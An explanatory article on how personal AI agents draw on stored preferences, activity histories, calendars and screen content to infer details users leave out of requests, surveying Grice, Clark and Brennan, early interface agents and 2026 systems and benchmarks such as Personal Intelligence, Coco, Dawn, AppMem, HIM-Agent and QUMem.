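# How personal AI agents use memory and context to infer what users leave unsaid

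## What it means to fill a gap from what the agent already knows

A personal AI agent is software that carries out tasks for one person, such as booking tables, answering mail, moving meetings and buying things. Today's agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. People talk to an agent much as they would to a human assistant, so they leave things out. A typical request is "Book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow." It doesn't include the restaurant's name, the time or the number of people, so nobody could make the booking from those words alone.

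Suppose the agent can read the user's past reservations, and eleven of the last fourteen were at a restaurant called Harborline Seafood. That is about the best evidence the agent could get, without asking, of which restaurant the user wants. But the user has eaten there at 6:30 and at 8:00, alone, as a couple and once in a party of seven, so the reservations don't show what time to book or who is coming tomorrow.

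An instruction like this is *underspecified* because it leaves out details the agent needs to do what the user wants. Each missing detail is a *gap*, so the restaurant request has three. An *inferable detail* is a gap that the user's history gives enough evidence to fill. An *ask-only detail* is one that no available record contains, so only the user can supply it. Both this distinction and the restaurant request come from *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of phone agents. *Personal context* is everything the agent can consult about the user, including stored memory, connected apps, the calendar, location and the screen. *Memory* is the part of personal context that the agent keeps and reuses across sessions.

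What counts as "available" depends on the agent's access. If tomorrow's calendar has an entry reading "dinner, Ana + Raj, 7:30", an agent with calendar access can fill all three gaps, while an agent given the same request without that access has to ask about two of them. "Well enough" is also imprecise. If a user has booked for two at 7:30 on each of the last thirty Fridays, an agent has decent grounds for assuming the same this Friday, even though party size depends on the occasion. A test designer can arrange the data so that the agent clearly should either fill each gap or ask about it, but real histories include cases where the right choice is unclear.

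Some gaps are hard to notice because the request looks complete. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a user who says "Turn on Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment. An agent can carry out the command exactly as stated, but the user may well expect calls from emergency contacts to get through and not have thought to mention it.

### Why people leave things out

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the classic account of how much people say, the philosopher Paul Grice treated conversation as a cooperative effort and listed maxims that participants expect each other to follow. His maxim of quantity has two parts: give as much information as the purpose requires, and don't give more. He had doubts about the second part, since saying too much might only waste time. But he also saw that extra words can mislead listeners, who look for a point in them. For example, if a user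 gives the name and address of the place where they eat every week, an assistant might be unsure whether they mean a different branch.

Grice thought the same expectations apply outside conversation. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Grice also admitted that he had framed his maxims around exchanging information, and that he needed to broaden the scheme to cover directing other people's actions, which is what a request to an agent does.

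He notes in passing that speakers sometimes can't be as informative as the situation requires without saying something they lack evidence for. The agent is in much the same position when the booking page has a mandatory field for party size and it has no evidence of the number. It can leave the job unfinished, ask, or make something up.

Grice's maxim of Quantity explains why the user leaves out the restaurant's name, but it is worse at explaining why the user also leaves out the time, which the agent has no way of knowing. Clark and Brennan (1991) explain this better in *Grounding in Communication*. They object that accounts like Grice's assume flawless utterances, when real speakers are rushed, make mistakes, and often don't know enough about the listener to phrase things properly. So people say something incomplete and let the listener help finish it. On this view, they try to minimize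 the total work that both sides do. A request with no time in it is then a sensible way to start, provided the agent asks "what time?"

Clark and Brennan use the term *common ground* for the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the two sides rely on. A reservation log on a phone is information about the user, but it becomes common ground only if the user also assumes that the agent has it. A user who says "my usual restaurant" is making that assumption. Clark and Brennan call the process of adding to common ground *grounding*. People aim for understanding "sufficient for current purposes", which is well short of certainty. Booking a table that anyone can cancel presumably requires less understanding than booking a non-refundable flight.

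People with a shared history can communicate in fewer words. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recounts experiments from the 1960s in which pairs of people described unfamiliar patterns to each other over the telephone. Over time, the pairs developed their own ways of referring to the patterns and needed fewer words and clarifications.

Chatbots were at first poor partners in this respect. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared logs of people chatting with earlier OpenAI models against conversations in which a human played the assistant. The models and the human assistants both asked for clarification in only 2% of turns, while chatbot users did so in 6%. The two kinds of assistant differed more in follow-up questions, which seek additional information and would seem to include "for how many people?".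 Chatbot users asked nearly sixteen times as many of these as the models did, whereas users talking to a human asked only 1.7 times as many as the assistant. Chatbot users also spent about 23% of their turns correcting or rewording things, against 7% for people talking to a human. The tasks in the two sets of conversations differed, which could account for part of this, but the pattern is what one would expect from assistants that filled gaps by assumption.

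### From old bookings to a new one

Several steps lie between the fourteen old reservations and tomorrow's table. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, write the sequence like this:

$$H \xrightarrow{\text{write}} M \xrightarrow{\text{retrieve}} \widetilde{M} \xrightarrow{\text{agent}} \hat{a}$$

The system writes a memory, *M*, from the history of past interactions, *H*. When a new request arrives, *retrieval* selects the parts of memory, $\widetilde{M}$, to show the model, and the agent then picks an action, $\hat{a}$.

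In the restaurant case, the system might condense the fourteen bookings into the note "usually eats at Harborline Seafood". When the request comes in, a search over the notes returns that one, perhaps along with one about a shellfish allergy and several irrelevant ones. The model reads these notes alongside the request, fills in Harborline as the restaurant, and finds nothing for the time or the party size. It then either makes the booking or asks the user a question.

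The last arrow in the formula covers two decisions that are better treated separately: which value to fill in and whether to act on it. An agent can choose the right restaurant and still be wrong to book it without checking with the user.

Writing notes also loses information. Suppose the three bookings elsewhere are the most recent ones, because the user has found a new favorite. The note about Harborline then leaves out the most important fact, and no search over the notes can recover it. A system can avoid this particular loss by skipping the writing step and giving the model the raw history, but the model then has to read and sift far more text on every request.

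### The price of not asking

Each time the agent fills a gap correctly by itself, the user has one less question to answer. If an assistant has fourteen of the user's restaurant bookings on file and still asks which restaurant to book, it is little more useful than the booking site.

The agent can also guess wrong. Many wrong guesses are easy to correct, because the user sees "Harborline, 7:30, two people" on the screen and changes it. A *silent guess* is more harmful. The agent assumes a detail it could only have learned by asking, and doesn't tell the user, who then arrives at the restaurant with five friends and finds a table booked for two.

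The other drawback is that the agent needs personal data. It needs the reservation history to infer the restaurant, and the calendar, and maybe the messages in which the friends arranged the dinner, to infer the party size. According to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*, a personal agent without access to a calendar or a credit card is little more than a "glorified chatbot". The user's data stays exposed for as long as the agent has access, even on days when it infers nothing.

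*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that asking the user a question is always the safe option, with no drawback beyond a few seconds' delay. In the study, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or arranging a group dinner. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Some of its recommendations were designed to break a requirement stated outright in the task description. In one scenario, the user needs a smart lock within a week, and the assistant asks whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone do it. A recommendation could respect that preference and still miss the deadline.

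The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, mistakes included. They were most likely to let a mistake through when it was in the part of the decision the assistant had asked about. The mistakes were planted, so the experiment can't show how often asking a question leads to a worse result overall. A question that supplies a missing fact will often be worth asking even if people then check the recommendation less carefully.

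### Assistants before language models

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two early attempts at this problem, a mail sorter and a calendar manager built at the MIT Media Laboratory that learned by "looking over the shoulder" of the user. Each agent stored situations together with what the user did in them. When a new email arrived, the mail sorter compared it with the stored cases on features such as the sender and the words in the subject line, giving more weight to features that had gone along with the user's past choices. It then predicted the action that the few closest cases best supported.

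It also computed a confidence for each prediction, which was high when the nearest cases agreed with each other and were close to the new one. The agent offered a suggestion when confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold, and acted without asking when it was above a higher "do-it" threshold. The user set both thresholds separately for each type of action, so they could require more confidence for actions that were hard to undo. The agent could explain itself by showing the past cases it had relied on, and it deleted its oldest examples when memory filled up, partly to keep up with changing habits.

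In tests on several months' worth of simulated meeting problems, seven such calendar agents learned to make mostly correct predictions, and almost all of their wrong predictions had low confidence. Maes and Kozierok expected the agents to learn more slowly from real users, who are less consistent. They also said the method can work only if the user's behavior is repetitive and differs from other people's. "My usual restaurant" meets both conditions, but tomorrow's party size generally doesn't follow a repeated pattern.

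*Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) described a calendar apprentice at Carnegie Mellon University that a secretary began using daily in 1991 to manage a faculty member's calendar. It filled gaps by suggesting details of a meeting, such as the place and duration, and learned from the user's corrections. Wrong guesses did little harm, because the user saw each suggestion before it took effect and correcting it took about as much effort as filling in the detail from scratch. A few years later, Eric Horvitz's LookOut addressed whether to act on an appointment mentioned in email or ask the user first. *Like an Intuitive and Courteous Butler* (Yorke-Smith, Saadati and colleagues, 2009) described a desktop assistant with a separate layer for judging when help was appropriate.

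The voice assistants released to the public inferred less than these prototypes did. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026) dates Siri to 2011, Alexa to 2014 and Google Assistant to 2016. Shivam notes in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* that such assistants have generally relied on predefined commands.

Language models removed several of these limits. Maes and Kozierok had to hand-code the features their agent could notice, and each agent worked inside one application. A language model can read a reservation log, a calendar entry and a chat about dinner as plain text, and use all of them for the same booking. It can also ask a question in ordinary words, whereas the 1993 agent mostly withheld its suggestions when it was unsure. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a personalized agent as a policy, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, p_u)$, in which the action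 $a_t$ depends on the state of the outside world $s_t$, the agent's internal state $h_t$, and a representation $p_u$ of this user's preferences. Two users with different $p_u$ can type the same sentence about their usual restaurant and get different bookings. Part of $p_u$ comes from what users state outright, but they state little, so systems often infer preferences from behavior.

Meta released its personal AI agent, Muse, in September 2026, and more than 10 million people downloaded the app in just over a month. According to Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*, a rival agent from the startup Instinct keeps running notes from its conversations so that a user's preferences carry over to the next task.

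## What stored preferences, past behaviour, calendars and the screen can reveal

Instinct keeps notes from its conversations, but an agent with broad access can also read what a user has bought and booked, what they have planned for next week, and what is on their screen now. Each kind of record fills some gaps in what the user says well and others badly, and each can mislead an agent in its own way. Google's Personal Intelligence is a useful example because it draws on most of these records and Google has published a fairly frank list of the product's mistakes.

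Personal Intelligence lets Gemini, Google's assistant, consult a user's Google data while it works on a request. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced it in January for paying subscribers in the United States, who could connect Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search with one tap. Google's help page lists the data as mail, calendar and files; photos and whatever Google has derived from them; saved activity from Search, Maps and Shopping; and YouTube history. Users who connect Photos must first identify their own face. By May, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings Calendar To Personal Intelligence In AI Mode*, the feature had reached nearly 200 countries and no longer required a subscription. *Google is making Gemini and Search work better* (Sood, 2026) reported in October that Google was expanding its connected apps to more than 50 integrations.

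### What users have said about themselves

Woodward gives "Remember, I prefer window seats" as an example of something a user might tell Gemini. Once the agent has stored that sentence, it has one less detail to infer the next time it books a flight. Because the user stated the preference, the agent doesn't have to work out the reasons behind their past behaviour. Statements can also rule things out. A user with no steak in their purchase history might be a vegetarian or might just not have bought any lately, but if they have said "I don't eat meat", the agent can exclude steak.

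An agent can rely on a stored preference, such as a note that the user likes window seats, only while the preference still holds. People have a reason to tell an assistant about a new preference, because they want something from it, but little reason to go back and withdraw an old one. The note can therefore remain for years after the preference has changed, with nothing in it to indicate that it is out of date.

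An agent can overlook even a current statement of preference. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's paper on the feature, describes a user who says "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Gemini sometimes misses such corrections, often when the request is ambiguous. This one is also hard to apply because "usually" allows unspecified exceptions.

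### What users have done

An *activity history* is a time-ordered record of what the user did on their devices. Together with receipts, bookings and photos, it is the best source for a person's habits, such as which restaurant they book or which brand of coffee they reorder. These records also contain facts that the user has forgotten or never knew.

Woodward says he was in line at a tire shop when he realized he didn't know the tire size for his 2019 Honda minivan. He concedes that any chatbot can look that up, but Gemini also suggested one option for daily driving and another for all weather conditions, citing family road trips to Oklahoma it had found in Google Photos. When he reached the counter and needed his license plate number, Gemini read it from a picture in Photos. It also searched Gmail to help identify the van's exact trim.

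The plate and the trim are facts about the van, so Gemini only had to find the right picture and the right email, and Woodward could check the answer by looking at the van. Suggesting all-weather tires depended on a guess that the family would keep driving to Oklahoma. The guess is reasonable, and it did no harm because Gemini presented the tires as an option. If Gemini had ordered them, it would have been acting on some holiday photos, which are much weaker evidence of future trips than a picture of the plate is of its number.

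Woodward also describes how this kind of inference fails. Gemini might infer from hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course that they love golf, when they actually love their son and go to watch him. More photos wouldn't help, because a devoted parent and a keen golfer would both have a library full of golf courses. The user can correct the mistake by saying "I don't like golf", but has to notice it first, which is easier if Gemini recommends a set of clubs than if it ranks hotels near golf courses slightly higher. Gemini tries to identify which connected sources it used, which should help, though Woodward doesn't promise that it will always do so.

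A user's history can also reflect other people's tastes. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who buys heavy metal tickets for a brother's birthday and then gets suggestions for nearby heavy metal concerts. Shared household accounts have the same problem, since one person's YouTube history may be mostly what their children watch.

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) calls the golf mistake the *inversion problem*, a term from earlier work for software that models what people do but leaves out the state of mind behind it. In one example, a student has ChatGPT do her homework even though she wants to learn the subject. An assistant that learns from her behavior will offer to do more of her homework.

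### What users have planned

A calendar entry usually has a title and a time, and perhaps a place and a list of guests. It can show things about tomorrow that past behavior can't, such as whether the evening is free and how many people are coming to dinner. Google connected Calendar to AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, in July 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, when a user asks for dinner spots, AI Mode can now take into account whether they already have plans that night.

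People don't always update their calendars when plans change. Suppose Raj drops out of the 7:30 dinner by text message. The calendar still lists him, so an agent that reads only the calendar will book for three. Months later, the same entry looks like evidence that the user had dinner with Raj. Bookings and receipts can be out of date in the same way. According to Venkatachary, Gemini often treats a confirmation email as proof that the user attended the event or kept the purchase, and misses the later cancellation or return. It might recommend the next book in a series to someone who returned the first one the day after buying it. It also mixes up dates, and may treat an upcoming application deadline as past.

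An empty evening in the calendar is weak evidence that the user is free, because many people write down dentist appointments but not dinner with their family.

Calendars are also complicated by agents writing to them. In AI Mode, Gmail and Photos only supply information, but the Calendar connection can also create entries. If an agent assumes a party of two and adds "dinner for two" to the calendar, the entry looks just like a plan the user made. If the agent checks the calendar the following week, it may take its own guess as confirmation.

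### What is on the screen

If a user says "Tell her I'm running late" with a message thread from their sister open, the thread probably shows who "her" is, while seating preferences and old restaurant bookings won't. The screen is the best source for interpreting words like "this", "her" and "that one", which people use because they can see what they are talking about and assume the agent can too.

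Siri AI, the rebuilt version of Apple's assistant, uses the screen to work out what users mean. In its June announcement, Apple (2026) gave the example of a user who gets a text about a potluck and asks Siri what to bring. On a Mac, users can control-click an image, a file or some text and ask about it. On the Vision Pro headset, they can look at something in an app window or in the room and ask about it. A click is better evidence of what "this" means than a glance, since people look at a lot of things they have no questions about.

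Apple released Siri AI on September 14, 2026. According to IBTimes Australia's *Apple Releases iOS 27 With Long-Awaited Siri AI Overhaul*, it is an opt-in beta that reads text messages, emails and calendar appointments. It can also search photos, as well as outside apps whose developers have connected them to Spotlight, Apple's search tool. When drafting a message, Siri can copy the way the user normally writes to that person, such as short bullet points for a manager. Few users would think to specify this, but their sent mail contains many examples. ChatGPT's memory feature draws on less information. Zhao and colleagues class it with methods that learn from users' interactions with the system itself, which they consider a limited view of a person.

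An agent should not assume that a person wanted what they saw on their screen. Someone may have a page about Lisbon open because a colleague sent the link, or because they are helping a parent book a trip. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built a desktop agent that watches the screen continuously, and they instruct its model not to treat visible content as proof of a lasting preference. They also instruct it not to assume that the latest screenshot shows the whole current screen, because a user with two monitors may be reading one and typing on the other.

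### Fitting a life into the model's view

The model can't always read all these records at once. Gemini 3, the model behind Personal Intelligence at launch, could take in a million tokens at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Venkatachary writes that one user's emails and photos alone often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Google therefore uses a technique it calls *context packing*, in which the system finds the pieces of personal data that seem relevant to the current request and gives them to the model, partly in condensed form.

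Venkatachary's example is the request "Plan a list of restaurants for my upcoming trip that are near my hotel." The request doesn't name the city, the hotel, the dates or the kind of food. The model searches recent emails for the trip and finds the hotel reservation, which gives the location. The flight's arrival time limits when the first dinner can be. Past restaurant reservations suggest what the user likes, as do places they have saved but never visited, which he calls "aspirational spots".

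The selection can also miss relevant records. If a user asks for a summary of last month's activities, Gemini may have information for only a fraction of them. The model then can't reliably tell whether a record doesn't exist or the search failed to return it, so a detail it could have inferred can look like one it has to ask about. The agent may ask an unnecessary question or, worse, fill the gap from whatever the search did return.

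In a test by the marketing agency iPullRank, reported by Search Engine Journal, connecting Gmail changed the brands that AI Mode named in response to identical prompts. This doesn't show that the new brands suited the user better. Google's paper describes types of error but gives no figures for how often they occur.

### Coco: learning when one user wants help

The records discussed so far are mostly by-products of booking, paying and arranging things. Some researchers have tried learning directly from watching the user at the computer. Coco, the agent in *Deep Personalization*, runs on the user's desktop all day and tries to infer when the user would welcome an offer of help.

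One part of it, the Observer Agent, takes screenshots along with the user's mouse and keyboard actions, and throws away frames that are nearly identical. For each short stretch of activity, a model writes down what the user did and what they seem to be trying to achieve. It then decides whether to offer help and gives a reason. Shao and colleagues write this as

$$(y_t, h_t) = \mathcal{O}(s_t, h_{t-1})$$

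where $s_t$ is the recent screen activity, $h_{t-1}$ is the context built up before it, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the Observer Agent. The output $y_t$ is 1 if Coco should offer help and 0 if it should stay quiet, and $h_t$ is the updated context. That context comes from a memory that holds the notes together with broader statements about the user, each linked to the notes that support it.

When Coco decides to help, it shows a small pop-up. It treats a click as a sign that the decision was right and a dismissal as a sign that it was wrong. Learning from these signals alone would teach Coco to stay quiet, because users can only dismiss offers they see. So it also searches its notes for times when it stayed quiet and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation many times or opened a chatbot, and it treats these as missed chances to help. It then uses the corrected examples either to fine-tune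 the model or to add rules to the model's instructions, with a limit of fifty.

One of the researchers ran Coco for a week and then read the rules it had written. By the second day, it had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant an opportunity to help. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a TODO but not when they were scrolling through the document to check it. By the seventh, it also distinguished between writing missing text, where the researcher welcomed help, and adding material they had already verified, which they preferred to do themselves. A final step condenses such rules into a short description of the user's intentions, and its prompt instructs the model not to mistake frequent use of an application for a preference.

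Coco doesn't fully avoid the golf mistake, however. Its prompt for finding missed chances includes a rule against inferring a preference from silence. Yet if the user doesn't click on a pop-up before it disappears, Coco counts that as a rejection, even though the user may have been on the phone.

To test the method without recording real people, Shao and colleagues took 108 sessions of existing computer-use data and had a model label the moments when each of four invented users might want help. These users ranged from one who likes to hand over repetitive work to one who wants help mainly when stuck. Agents were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the agent catches most of the moments when the user wants help and most of its offers are welcome. Three models averaged between 0.12 and 0.19 without adaptation, and the better of the two adaptation methods raised their averages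 to between 0.35 and 0.48.

An agent that offers help often can score well on F1. Based on the numbers of wanted and unwanted offers in the test data, an agent that offered help at every moment would average about 0.44, higher than two of the three adapted models. Accuracy is more informative here. The model with the highest F1 made the right decision 65% of the time before adaptation, about what it would get by never offering help, and 78% afterwards. Adaptation did improve it, but by less than the F1 scores suggest.

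Unadapted models that were given the same description of the user's preferences that had guided the labels reached only 0.27 to 0.39, below the best adapted version in each case. A description such as "prefers guidance and explanation over silent takeover" is accurate but leaves open whether a particular moment is a good one to interrupt. The adapted models may also have picked up habits of the labeling model that a human user wouldn't share.

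Ten people then used Coco at work for a week. An approximate F1 score, based on their ratings, dismissals and requests for help, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten got no suggestion they found helpful on the first day, but all six had received one by the end. The study had no comparison group using an agent that didn't adapt, so some of the rise may have come from people learning what Coco was good for. One participant, for instance, accepted Coco's suggestion of quiz questions while she was studying and kept returning to it.

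Coco mainly learns when help is welcome. It wouldn't be much use for working out how many people are coming to tomorrow's dinner, although its notes might include a chat in which the friends discussed the number.

### Dawn: looking for the reason behind the behavior

Zhao and colleagues address the inversion problem directly with a method called behavior latticing. It starts with observations drawn from screenshots, such as which document the user edited. A model then searches a day's observations for ones that conflict or recur, and writes an "insight", a guess about the motive behind them. It repeats this step on the daily insights to produce broader ones that span several days. One observation can support several insights, so the links form a lattice. Each final insight comes with its supporting evidence and the settings in which it applies.

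In the paper's running example, Amy asks ChatGPT to make her paper more theoretically grounded, then rejects the result as "too pretentious". The system infers that she wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible, and it applies this inference only to her academic work. A search for similar items would probably not have linked her request and her rejection as a conflict.

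The method also depends heavily on which observations the model groups together. A user who juggles administrative tasks looks overcommitted if the model considers this alongside her volunteering for extra lab work, but she seems to be procrastinating if it considers this alongside many unfinished, more important tasks. Both may be true, but an agent should probably help an overcommitted person differently from a procrastinating one.

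Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. Half of the statements were insights from behavior latticing, and half came from an earlier system that sticks closer to the facts. The insights scored 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person is, against −0.37 for the factual statements. They scored lower for accuracy, at 1.30 against 1.72. That gap wasn't statistically significant, but with only nine people, this is weak evidence that the insights are equally accurate. One participant accepted the insight that they pursue multiple commitments without a single clear focus, a description that would also fit many students.

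The researchers also tested whether the insights improve what an agent does. They built an agent called Dawn, which finds tasks in the user's screen activity, looks up the two most relevant insights and proposes something it could do. For a doctoral student preparing a research presentation, an agent with information only about the task offered to write an outline. Dawn offered a practice session with questions her committee might ask, because it had inferred that she used AI partly to cope with pressure over gaps in her knowledge. If she had typed "help me with my presentation", she would have left unsaid what kind of help she wanted.

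Twelve other people rated 140 such proposals on a scale from 1 to 7. Dawn's scored 4.60 for addressing their underlying needs, against 3.84 for the agent without insights, and both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. So the insights seem to have brought the proposals closer to what people cared about without making them less immediately useful, although the raters judged proposals, not finished work. When the researchers let the agents carry out a sample, they completed 72% of the actions.

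Some of the insights were wrong in ways that more facts might not have fixed. The system identified that one participant's evenings cooking with friends competed with his research, and presented this as a problem. He agreed that the two competed, but not that he should cook less. Other errors came from the short observation period. One participant recorded her screen during spring break, and several insights didn't match how she saw herself the rest of the year. Dawn had access to its users' calendars when carrying out tasks, but it built its insights from screenshots alone.

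## How long histories are condensed into memory and searched

Which gaps an agent can fill from a long history depends on how it writes its memory and how it searches that memory later.

*MemU-Bench* (Liu, Lu et al., 2026) tests phone agents with requests like "modify the meeting time". In one task, the user wants to move a group meeting from May 7 to 4 p.m. on May 6, but the instruction doesn't include the dates or the time. The agent has to find them in hundreds of screenshots of phone use, most of them unrelated to the meeting. Liu and colleagues built a memory system, AppMem, for such requests.

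### Following the meeting through AppMem

AppMem goes through the activity history ten screenshots at a time, along with the user's actions. Liu and colleagues call this a sliding window, although the blocks of ten don't overlap. For each app that appears in a block, a model writes an entry with six fields:

$$m = \langle \text{app},\ \text{event},\ \text{details},\ t_{\text{start}},\ t_{\text{end}},\ \text{status} \rangle$$

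When the user first set up the meeting, the entry might have listed the calendar as the app, "created a group meeting" as the event, and the date and time as details. The model is prompted to record names, prices, quantities and other specifics, and to avoid vague summaries such as "User browsed the app". The status is "finished" if the user reached an end point, such as sending a message, and "ongoing" if they left something incomplete, such as a half-filled form.

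AppMem needs the status because people switch apps mid-task. One history in the test has 179 switches. For each new entry, AppMem looks up the most recent earlier entry for the same app. If that entry is ongoing, the model merges the two, and if it is finished, the new entry stands alone. A user who starts creating a meeting, answers a message and returns to the calendar therefore leaves one calendar entry instead of two. If the two entries conflict, the merged entry keeps the newer value. This is enough for a changed quantity in a shopping cart but not for an outdated belief about the user.

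When the user asks to modify the meeting time, the model gets a list of the apps in memory and picks those likely to help, in this case the calendar. AppMem fetches every calendar entry, and the model extracts the relevant one, the meeting on May 7. The model then checks whether the agent has enough information to act. Memory doesn't have to supply details the agent can find in the app itself, such as where the meeting is on the calendar. But the calendar doesn't contain the new time, so AppMem removes it from the list and picks again. Suppose a colleague proposed the new time in a text message. The second round finds "4 p.m. on May 6" among the messaging entries, and the agent then has enough information to change the meeting.

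AppMem searches for at most three rounds, and then the agent goes ahead with whatever it has. This is reasonable in a test where every missing detail is somewhere in the history. If the missing detail can only come from the user, three failed rounds would be a good reason to ask, but AppMem has no step for doing so.

### Remembering the answer or hunting for it

MemU-Bench has 118 underspecified instructions based on 29 user histories. In one instruction, the user wants an alarm set for as long as a recipe takes, and in another they want to call the repairman a friend told them about. Operators created the histories by following rough outlines on an emulated Android phone and adding accidental touches and pointless app switches, so the histories don't come from real users' daily lives. Liu and colleagues then saved the state of the phone so each agent starts with the same messages and calendar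 entries the operator left.

This means the colleague's message is still on the phone, and an agent with no memory at all can open one app after another until it comes across the new time. To separate this from recall, Liu and colleagues use a measure called success weighted by path length, or SPL:

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \cdot \frac{h_i}{\max(a_i,\, h_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $s_i$ is 1 if the agent completes task $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $h_i$ is the number of steps a human needed, and $a_i$ is the number the agent took. If a human moves the meeting in eight steps, an agent that also takes eight gets full credit, and one that takes sixteen because it read the inbox first gets half. The measure also depends on skills other than memory, since an agent that remembers the time but struggles with the date picker loses credit too.

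The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed, with SPL in parentheses. In the "plain summary" condition, the model keeps one text about the user and updates it after every ten screenshots.

| Model | No history | Plain summary | AppMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.7 (15.7) | 67.0 (57.6) | 73.7 (66.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.4 (16.4) | 40.7 (31.7) | 64.4 (54.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.8 (14.2) | 52.5 (45.3) | 55.1 (49.0) |

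For GPT-5.5 and Claude, most of the improvement came from having any record of the past, and its format mattered much less. GPT-5.5 completed 28 tasks without history, 79 with the summary and 87 with AppMem. Seven of the eight tasks gained by using AppMem instead of the summary came from the longer histories, which have more than 700 screenshots. This makes sense because a longer history gives a running summary more chances to drop something. Gemini gained 28 tasks from AppMem over the summary, while Claude gained only three, which could easily be chance because each model did a single full run.

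Liu and colleagues also looked at why agents fail, using Qwen3.5, a large open model from Alibaba. With AppMem, the model failed on 33.1% of tasks because the information was missing, and on 14.4% even though it had retrieved the right information. It handled the phone fairly well once it knew what to do.

Removing merging from AppMem lowered Qwen3.5's SPL from 47.1 to 42.4 and nearly doubled the size of the memory. Removing only the step that guesses the app raised SPL slightly, to 48.5, but retrieval then used almost three times as much text, so this step mainly saves money.

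People often make requests like these because they have forgotten the details themselves, so the agent can't always get those details by asking. Qwen3.5 completed 39.0% of the tasks when it had no history but could ask a user who gave only rough clues, compared with 52.5% when it used AppMem.

### HIM-Agent: grouping what a user does repeatedly

A single message can contain a fact such as a new meeting time, but a user may never state a preference. If someone always orders from the same delivery app without saying so, the evidence is spread over dozens of orders, none of which shows the preference on its own.

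*PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this, AndroidIntent, and a memory system, HIM-Agent. The test is based on about 20,000 records of 91 people using their phones over two months. Each record contains an instruction, the time, the setting and the actions that carried the instruction out. The first 80% of each person's records served as history. In the remaining 20%, annotators looked for things the person had done before and marked 775 preferences and 215 routines. A preference is something the user has done often enough that a brief instruction suffices. A routine is so regular that an agent could predict it from the time and setting, without an instruction. For each preference, the annotators chose a shorter version of the instruction that left out the part an agent could recover from history.

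On average, a user had about ten preferences and three to five routines in the test period, and some had no clear routines. Most of what most users did fell into neither category, so two months of history may help with only a minority of what people do on their phones.

HIM-Agent groups records and updates the groups once a day. Two records belong together if their instructions are similar and the user carried them out in similar ways. HIM-Agent compares instructions by combining a score for similarity of meaning with the share of words they have in common, because phone requests are short and full of app and product names, which can distort a score based on meaning alone. It compares actions using dynamic time warping, which aligns sequences of different lengths, so that an extra scroll doesn't make two coffee orders look unrelated. It then picks a typical instruction and a typical series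 of actions to represent each group.

Each stable group goes into the preference memory. To decide whether it is also a routine, HIM-Agent computes a confidence score:

$$\Phi(P) = H_{\text{state}} + L_{\text{record}} + R_{\text{consist}}$$

For a group $P$ of records, $H_{\text{state}}$ measures how regular their time and setting are, $L_{\text{record}}$ reflects how many there are, and $R_{\text{consist}}$ measures how similar they are. Someone who orders from one coffee app at all hours has a preference. If they order from it at 8:40 every weekday on the way to work, they also have a routine, and HIM-Agent can suggest the order before they ask.

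Lyu and colleagues scored agents by comparing their steps with what the user had done. Their main score gives early steps the most weight, since an agent that opens the wrong shopping app is unlikely to get the rest right. Qwen3-VL, a small open model, scored 26.6 on the shortened instructions without any history. It scored 33.2 with the user's recent records, 35.4 with the most similar records, 35.2 with a profile written by a language model, and 42.3 with HIM-Agent. It scored 52.9 with the complete instructions, so HIM-Agent recovered about 60% of the points lost by shortening them.

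This result needs caution for two reasons. First, an agent loses points if it reaches the same goal by a different route, which affects every method. Second, the way candidates were chosen for the annotators may favor HIM-Agent in particular. Lyu and colleagues first filtered the records by how similar and how regular they were, using measures much like HIM-Agent's own. People checked the candidates afterwards, but they were less likely to see preferences that such measures miss.

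The results for routines are less encouraging. Lyu and colleagues collected 100 moments when the user needed no help. GPT-5.1 made a suggestion at 62% of them when it worked from recent records, and at 49% with HIM-Agent. With HIM-Agent, it also caught slightly more of the moments when a suggestion was appropriate, 81.4% against 78.3%. But even a 49% rate of unneeded suggestions at such moments would make an assistant frustrating to use.

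### QUMem: working out what to look for

HIM-Agent determines a user's preferences before any request comes in. *QUMem* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does more of that work once it has a request to interpret.

QUMem divides conversations into episodes. A small model reads the user's messages in order and starts a new episode whenever a message no longer continues the same event or task. A larger model then goes through each episode three times to extract three kinds of memory: facts, preferences and "transferable insights", broader principles that might apply elsewhere. In one example, the fact is that the user joined a swimming club, the preference is for swimming classes with a supportive atmosphere, and the insight is that the user tends to choose low-pressure places to exercise. Each memory has a position in time and a link to the messages that support it.

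When a request arrives, QUMem calls a model three more times. The first call lists what the system needs to find out about the user. The second turns that list into searches and chooses which kinds of memory to search. The third reads the results and describes the parts of the user's current state that matter for the request.

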